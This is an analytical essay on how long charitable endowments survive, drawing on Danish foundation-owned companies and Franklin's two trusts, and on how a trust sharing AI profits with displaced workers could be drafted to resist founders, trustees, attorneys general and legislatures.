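A better method would start with a complete list from one time and place, such as every endowment recorded in an English county in 1700, and trace each of them. The researcher would record separately whether the charity still existed, what had happened to its money and what it now paid for, and would distinguish funds that failed from those that merged or deliberately spent everything.

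### Companies owned by Danish foundations

The most careful survival figures come from Denmark, where founders quite often give control of a company to a foundation. The foundation's charter usually makes owning the company its main aim. The foundation has no shareholders who could demand a sale, and unless it goes bankrupt, nobody can dissolve it while its purpose remains valid.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 companies owned by industrial foundations with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012 and excluding financial firms and very small ones. They estimated that about 30% of the foundation-owned companies lasted beyond the age of 40, against 10% of the others. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which allows for companies that were still operating when the data ended.

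That comparison overstates the foundations' advantage. A founder typically hands over an established company, perhaps 30 years old, so a company that failed after five years never had the chance to join the foundation group. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare only companies that had reached 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had gone, compared with 80% of the others, or about 1.2% and 5.2% a year. The gap is still large, but some companies are older than 30 when their founders hand them over, so part of the head start remains.

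Foundation ownership may not have caused the difference. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, and relied less on debt. Founders may also choose this structure for companies that were already likely to last. When the researchers compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones and adjusted for size and profits, they found no statistically clear difference in how often companies closed or disappeared through a merger.

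The study is also about companies, whose fate can differ from that of the foundations that own them. A foundation could sell a failing business and keep going on the proceeds, or own a thriving one and neglect its charitable work. The study excluded foundations for which business was secondary to charity, a group that would include an AI benefit trust that held shares mainly to fund a public purpose. The results are more relevant to a trust like Anthropic's, which exists to influence a company, but they show only that such companies can last, not whether they keep to a mission.

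### Franklin's two-hundred-year loans

Franklin, who died on 17 April 1790, left £1,000 to the people of Boston and £1,000 to the people of Philadelphia in an addition to his will. Each gift was worth about $4,500 at the time. According to *Ben's Life and Will*, his plan for the first hundred years was to lend the money to young married tradesmen who wanted to start their own businesses. Borrowers would repay with interest over ten years, according to History on the Net, and the repayments would pay for new loans.

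Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century, which is what £1,000 becomes at 5% a year if nothing is lost. According to the Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*, about three-quarters would then go to public works, and the rest would be lent out for another hundred years. He forecast more than £4 million by the end of the second century, according to My Modern Met.

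Some early borrowers did well. American History's *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving* (2009) mentions Charles Wells, a bricklayer who borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* lists defaults, incomplete records, lack of interest and graft. Officials in Philadelphia used large sums to cover the city's debts, and those in Boston spent money on favourite building projects. Franklin's rules about who could borrow also became hard to apply as the economy changed.

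| | Forecast for 1890 | Actual, 1890 | Actual, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | $582,000 | $431,756 | More than $4.6 million |
| Philadelphia | $582,000 | About $100,000 | $2.3 million |

Boston's fund grew at about 4.7% a year in its first century and Philadelphia's at about 3%. Slow losses left Philadelphia's fund with 17% of what Franklin had expected, though neither city lost its fund in a single disaster. The failure-rate formula counts only total losses, so it misses declines like Philadelphia's. On average, a fund that loses 2% of its value every year does as badly as one with a 2% yearly chance of losing everything.

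By 1990 both funds were far below the forecast, which was worth about $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's day. Boston gave its money to a technical college that the fund had helped establish in 1908, and Philadelphia spent its on job training for people leaving high school. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reported only about $520,000 for Philadelphia, probably the city's share alone, because Franklin had left most of the final sum to the state. Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* names several community foundations that received some of Pennsylvania's money.

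Franklin's two trusts are better evidence than most old endowments because he was famous and had fixed the end date in advance, so people would probably have heard about a failure. The trusts lasted a combined 400 years without a total loss. If the yearly risk of a total loss had been 0.75%, the chance of that record would have been only 5%, which suggests that the true risk was lower. But both funds were in the same country, which had no revolution after Franklin's death. If they count as a single run of 200 years, the same reasoning rules out only risks above about 1.5%.

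It is harder to say whether Franklin's purpose survived. He wanted to help young people set up in a trade, and officials twice let the money go to other uses. But after two centuries, when the cities could spend what remained as they liked, both chose to spend it on teaching young people job skills.

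## What drafting can add to an AI benefit trust

Most published plans for sharing the gains from AI give much more detail on where the money would come from than on who could change the arrangement later. None of the main plans is an irrevocable charitable trust with a published deed. The best way to see what careful drafting can achieve is therefore to invent such a trust and test whether a founder, a trustee, an attorney general or a legislature could change it.

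### Proposals so far

The Windfall Clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of any extremely large profits, made before anyone knows which company will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) set out the idea, and a longer report followed in 2020. The payments work like an income tax with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket to give away |
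|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world produced $120 trillion a year, a company that made a $1.2 trillion profit would owe only $10.8 billion, or 0.9% of that profit. The obligation becomes heavy only at higher profits. In an example by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion owes about $488 billion.

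The Windfall Clause is a contract, not a trust. No property leaves the company until profits pass the first threshold, so until then an attorney general has no charitable fund to protect. The 2019 paper has no rule for amending the promise and leaves monitoring, enforcement and the choice of who distributes the money to later drafting. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company might use loopholes or accounting tricks, or refuse to pay. The company could also choose which country's law governs the contract. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, counts this as a modest advantage because a developer can look for the law that suits the agreement best. But a developer with doubts could use the same freedom to make the promise easier to escape.

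Some theoretical evidence suggests that companies would keep such a promise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) modelled companies racing to build powerful AI and found that they rarely wanted to withdraw from the promise, even after learning how capable their rivals were. But that result is about companies that are still competing, and one that had already won and owed $488 billion would have a much stronger reason to withdraw.

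The Windfall Trust began as a plan for a body that could receive such money. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, from the nonprofit that first developed the plan, describes a fund in which everyone on earth would own a share. It would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually provide everyone with a minimum income. A talk by Anna Yelizarova, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, listed legal forms that needed more study, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf. The choice matters because members can usually amend an association's rules by a vote, while a waqf is meant never to change. The Windfall Trust has since become what IACC's *Adrian Brown* calls a "nonprofit policy accelerator", which helps governments prepare for the economic effects of AI, and it offers no trust deed whose durability could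 be tested.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Anthropic's board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund's original 5% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The fund might make direct payments to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI.

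An LLC makes such payments easier. In *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), accounting professor Brian Mittendorf says an LLC can pay individuals in ways a charity cannot. A charity can pay people in need, but an equal payment to everyone probably isn't charitable. An LLC also doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026).

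The drawback of this freedom is that an LLC's owner can ordinarily change its rules, and no attorney general supervises it as a charity. Anthropic promised in October to publish more about how the fund will work. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps, who said the real test of such commitments comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". A fund that the company owns has little protection when that happens.

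Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would instead create a fund by law, giving the public a 50% stake, worth roughly $7 trillion, in the largest American AI companies. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) describes an independent commission that would run the fund and could block company decisions that hurt Americans. A first dividend of 5% would pay each person about $1,000 a year.

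A fund created by statute doesn't need to be charitable, so it can pay everyone equally. But a later Congress could cut its dividend by passing an ordinary law. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the state's oil dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

### A trust for people who lose work to AI

Suppose the founder of an AI company worth $1 trillion puts 10% of its shares into an irrevocable charitable trust. The deed requires five trustees to relieve hardship caused by job loss from AI. It limits help to people in need, so the trust very likely qualifies as charitable. The founder can appoint and replace the trustees, and the deed includes no other safeguards.

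If the founder wanted the shares back five years later, a request to cancel the trust would fail. A private sale to the founder would usually fail too, because American tax law penalises most sales between a private foundation and its major donors, even at a fair price. But the company may buy shares from the trust if it offers every shareholder the same terms.

If the founder holds 45 of the company's 100 votes, the 20% limit on foundation shareholdings will force the trust to sell most of its ten anyway. The founder's chosen trustees could sell all ten to the company. If no other shareholder accepted the company's offer, the founder would then have 45 of the remaining 90 votes, or half. The trust would receive a fair price and could still help the unemployed, but it would lose its influence over the company, so an irrevocable deed protects the trust's wealth much better than its votes.

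A trustee who wants to change the purpose has a harder task in court. Suppose that by 2045 most displaced workers receive a generous state income, and the trustee asks to spend the money on medical research. Under the cy-près test, the trustee must prove more than that research would do more good, as the Buck trustee discovered. But if relieving the remaining hardship took only $1 billion a year and the trust earned $10 billion, a judge could well find it wasteful to spend the other $9 billion on the original purpose.

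Trustees might be able to send the trust's money back to the founder's company without a court changing the deed. They could buy unemployed people subscriptions to the company's AI and call this retraining. An attorney general could sue, but would first have to notice the problem and find the staff to prove that the subscriptions did little good.

A hostile attorney general can't rewrite the deed alone, but can make it harder for the trustees to carry out. Suppose the trustees decide to sell $20 billion of shares to help call-centre workers in the Philippines who have lost their jobs. The attorney general, who is running for governor, asks a court to stop the sale and argues that the state's own unemployed should come first. The deed doesn't limit the trust to any place, so the trustees ought to win. But after two years of investigation they may prefer to settle by promising half the money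 to the state, even though no judge has found that they've done anything wrong.

A hostile legislature is the strongest opponent a trust can face. Congress could impose a special tax on foundations' AI shares and spend the revenue on unemployment benefits. The trustees would struggle to win public sympathy, because the money would go to the people the trust was meant to help. A trust is unusually easy to tax or absorb when its purpose is also a government's job, but a government that took money meant for medical research would have to defend spending it on something else.

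### A narrow purpose or a broad one

The founder could have written a narrower purpose, such as monthly cash payments to residents of Ohio whose employers replaced them with AI. Anyone could check a list of payments against that purpose, and subscriptions to the company's product would clearly violate it. This wording would stop a careless or disloyal trustee better than any general duty to relieve hardship.

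The narrow purpose could also fail within a few years. Employers may not record AI as the reason for a dismissal, and graduates who cannot find a first job would not count as dismissed. The state might also start paying the people the trust was meant to help. Any of these failures would send the trustees to court, where a judge would have to choose a new purpose with input from the attorney general.

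A trust to relieve poverty would almost never fail, since there will probably always be some poor people. But a judge could rarely find that its trustees had broken such a broad duty. They could give everything to one city, or spend it all on conferences about poverty. A broad purpose protects a trust from the courts mostly by letting future trustees make the changes that judges would otherwise make.

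A founder can take a middle course by ranking fallback purposes. The deed could direct the trustees to help people who have lost work to AI, or failing that, anyone out of work, or failing that, poor people anywhere. If the first purpose failed, a trustee with a favourite project would have to argue against the founder's second choice. In the National Fund case, the founder's lesser aim helped defeat the trustee's plan for general grants.

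This tool slows a trustee who wants a new purpose, but someone must decide when to move down the list. If the deed sets a number, such as fewer than 100,000 eligible applicants for three years running, trustees who prefer the second purpose could make the application form so difficult that few people finish it. If a court must approve each step, then in a crisis help could arrive a year late. The last recipient should not be a government body, given what happened to the Zeppelin Foundation.

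A founder can also combine a broad purpose with a few measurable rules. The deed might let trustees relieve hardship as they think best, but require at least 70% of each year's spending to go as cash to people below a stated income. A court could easily enforce the 70% rule, but it might also treat the rule as an administrative term and relax it through deviation, which would make it easier to change than the purpose. That drawback is acceptable because the trust would survive if the rule became obsolete.

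### Giving someone else a reason to sue

The hypothetical deed might include a gift over that sends the shares to an international aid charity if the trustees ever sold them to the founder or spent money on the company's products. This would deter both the founder and trustees loyal to the founder, because the trust could lose the shares if it benefited the founder. It would also work without an active attorney general, because the aid charity would monitor the trustees.

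A larger trust gives the aid charity more reason to bring a weak lawsuit. Even a 1% chance of winning $100 billion is worth $1 billion on average, so the charity could rationally spend $100 million on the case. Judges also dislike taking all of someone's property for a small breach, and may read the clause narrowly to avoid it. They would be less likely to resist a smaller penalty, such as the loss of one year's income, which would still give the aid charity enough reason to sue. A gift over would not stop a legislature, which could tax the aid charity too.

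A founder can instead give named outsiders the right to sue. The long dispute between Princeton University and the Robertson family shows what this can achieve and how much it can cost. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million to support graduate students at Princeton's school of public affairs. The money went into a separate foundation. Its board had four university representatives and three members chosen by the family, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*. Her husband, Charles, led the board until shortly before he died in 1981.

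The heirs sued in 2002, saying that the gift was meant to train people for diplomacy and that Princeton had ignored this. The Sun Journal reported that they wanted control of the money, probably to use it at another institution. Princeton denied misspending it and said that the dispute began over who should manage the investments, and that the family later shifted to challenging the university's academic decisions.

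The two sides settled in December 2008, before a trial that Princeton expected to last six to nine months. The foundation had held more than $900 million that June, but the financial crisis had since reduced that sum. Its assets moved to a new fund that Princeton alone controls and must still use for the graduate programme. The settlement cost $90 million, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, including $40 million to repay the family's legal costs. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) says that the $40 million came from the foundation's own funds. The other $50 million went to a new foundation that prepares students for government careers.

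Princeton Info's *Princeton Donor Lawsuit Settled* reports that Princeton had spent more than $40 million on its defence. Together, the two sides' lawyers cost over $80 million, more than twice the original gift (unadjusted for inflation) and about 9% of the fund's value in June 2008. The family had paid for its case through another charitable foundation, so charitable money funded both sides.

The family's seats on the board gave it a formal role that the Hershey alumni never had, and the threat of a trial won real concessions. But the family had only three votes to the university's four, so it could win only by suing. The settlement then ended the family's role in supervising the gift, and no judge decided whether Princeton had broken the terms. Shirley Tilghman, Princeton's president, said the arrangement had worked well while the donor was alive to explain what he wanted. After he died,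 his children had to rely on documents and memories to argue about what he had intended.

For the AI trust, named enforcers would mainly slow disloyal trustees and make up for a passive attorney general. A national association of food banks and a federation of trade unions would be sensible choices because they could see whether help was reaching people without work. They would need a legal budget and access to the accounts. A budget of $20 million a year would be 0.02% of a $100 billion fund, so the costs that hurt the Robertson gift would matter much less here.

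The larger drawback is that enforcers have their own aims. A union federation might object to helping people who had never joined a union, or to spending abroad. The deed should let enforcers make trustees follow the trust's purpose, but not let enforcers take the money themselves, and it should provide successors for enforcing organisations that close. The deed can't exclude the attorney general, because courts don't let a founder exempt a charity from public supervision.

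### Trustees the founder does not choose

The founder's power to replace trustees is the easiest weakness to fix. The founder could appoint the first board and then lose the power, leaving the trustees to choose their successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's trustees already choose their successors by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit.

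Such a board can resist a founder, but nobody outside it can easily correct it. Short renewable terms also give the majority power over dissenters, since three of five trustees could decline to renew a colleague who kept objecting. A single seven-year term would make each trustee more independent, but trustees would leave just as they had learned the job.

Outside bodies could choose the trustees instead. One seat might belong to the head of a medical charity and another to a group of universities. This protects against drift by an inward-looking board, but the outside bodies may lose interest or depend on the AI company for grants. If the founder still fills vacancies during the changeover, and one of five seats falls vacant each year, the founder will have chosen a majority of the board after three years. A founder who wants to give up control should give up the power to appoint trustees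 on the day the trust begins.

Independent trustees offer little protection against a legislature. They could make matters worse with an attorney general if they know nobody in the state and misjudge how voters will react to a sale.

### Fewer shares in one company

Selling some of the company's shares would protect the trust from a crash and from pressure by the founder, because the trust's wealth would no longer depend entirely on the founder's company. The 20% limit would also matter less. But the trust would lose votes, and if it sold early, it could miss most of the company's growth.

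A trust for displaced workers has an unusual reason to keep AI shares. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the trust would have the most money when they needed it most. An ordinary stock index would offer less of this protection, and shares in a single AI company would offer it only if that company succeeded.

Suppose five AI companies are worth the same today. One will become ten times as valuable and the other four will fail, but nobody knows which. A trust with $100 billion in one company has a one-in-five chance of ending up with $1 trillion and a four-in-five chance of ending up with nothing. A trust with $20 billion in each company will end up with $200 billion. The average result is the same, but only the second trust is certain to have money to help people.

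The deed could require the trustees to sell a tenth of the original shares each year and buy shares in other AI companies. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a founder to persuade them to wait. It would also give them a better answer to an attorney general who objected to a sale than the Hershey trustees had, with only a general power to invest. The trustees might have to sell at low prices in some years, and a court could suspend the schedule under the doctrine of deviation if a sale threatened the fund.

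### Assets and trustees abroad

Putting part of the fund in other countries is the main drafting defence against a hostile legislature. If a trust in Guernsey and another in Singapore each held $30 billion, an American tax on foundations might not reach that money. An attorney general would also have less influence over trustees who lived abroad.

This works badly for the original shares, because Delaware and Congress would still have power over a Delaware company if its owner moved abroad. The founder would first have to diversify the assets so that the foreign trusts held property outside the United States.

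Foreign trusts are also expensive. An American founder generally gets no income tax deduction for a gift to a foreign charity. The trustees need lawyers in each country, and a deed that qualifies as charitable in one may not qualify in another. A court can order a trustee within its jurisdiction to bring assets back from abroad and punish the trustee for refusing. Each new country adds another government that might become hostile to the trust.

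Timing affects how a court would see the arrangement. The judges dismissed the Utah church's belated transfer as evasion. Trustees could explain the arrangement much more convincingly if the trust had worked in three countries from the beginning, with recipients in each. Even then, voters may resent a fund that made its money in their country and keeps it elsewhere, which would make a hostile law more likely.

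### Spending before anyone can take it

Early spending helps against all four opponents, because none of them can easily recover money that people have already spent. A founder who gives up perpetuity can also help more people each year. The table assumes that the trust has sold its shares, starts with $100 billion and earns 5% a year after inflation. The last two columns estimate how much of that $100 billion would reach people on average if the trust had a constant yearly risk of losing everything. They discount later spending by 5% a year, so waiting affects the estimates only through this risk.

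| Plan | Spending each year | Reaches people at 1% yearly risk | Reaches people at 3% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend for ever | $5 billion | $83 billion | $61 billion |
| Spend over 20 years | $8 billion | $92 billion | $77 billion |
| Spend over 10 years | $13 billion | $95 billion | $86 billion |

Early spending has a modest advantage at a 1% risk and a large one at 3%, but the advantage disappears if the hardship comes late. A trust that spent everything by 2037 could not help people who lost their jobs in 2045, when AI might have replaced far more workers. It would also have sold shares that might have grown much faster than 5%.

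The deed could link spending to need instead of fixing an end date. For example, it might require the trustees to spend 5% of the fund in an ordinary year and 15% in any year when unemployment passed 10%. This would stop them from hoarding in a crisis, though trustees and enforcers might argue over the figures if governments changed how they counted the unemployed. AI could also cut wages without raising unemployment, and the rule would then leave many people without the extra help.

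Some early spending would help even a trust designed to last. If it paid $5,000 a year to a million households, it would use its whole $5 billion, and a politician who wanted to take the fund would have to explain the loss to those households. A trust that spent thirty years preparing for a crisis would have no such defenders. But the recipients would also vote and lobby for their own payments, which might make it hard for the trustees to move the money to people who needed it more.
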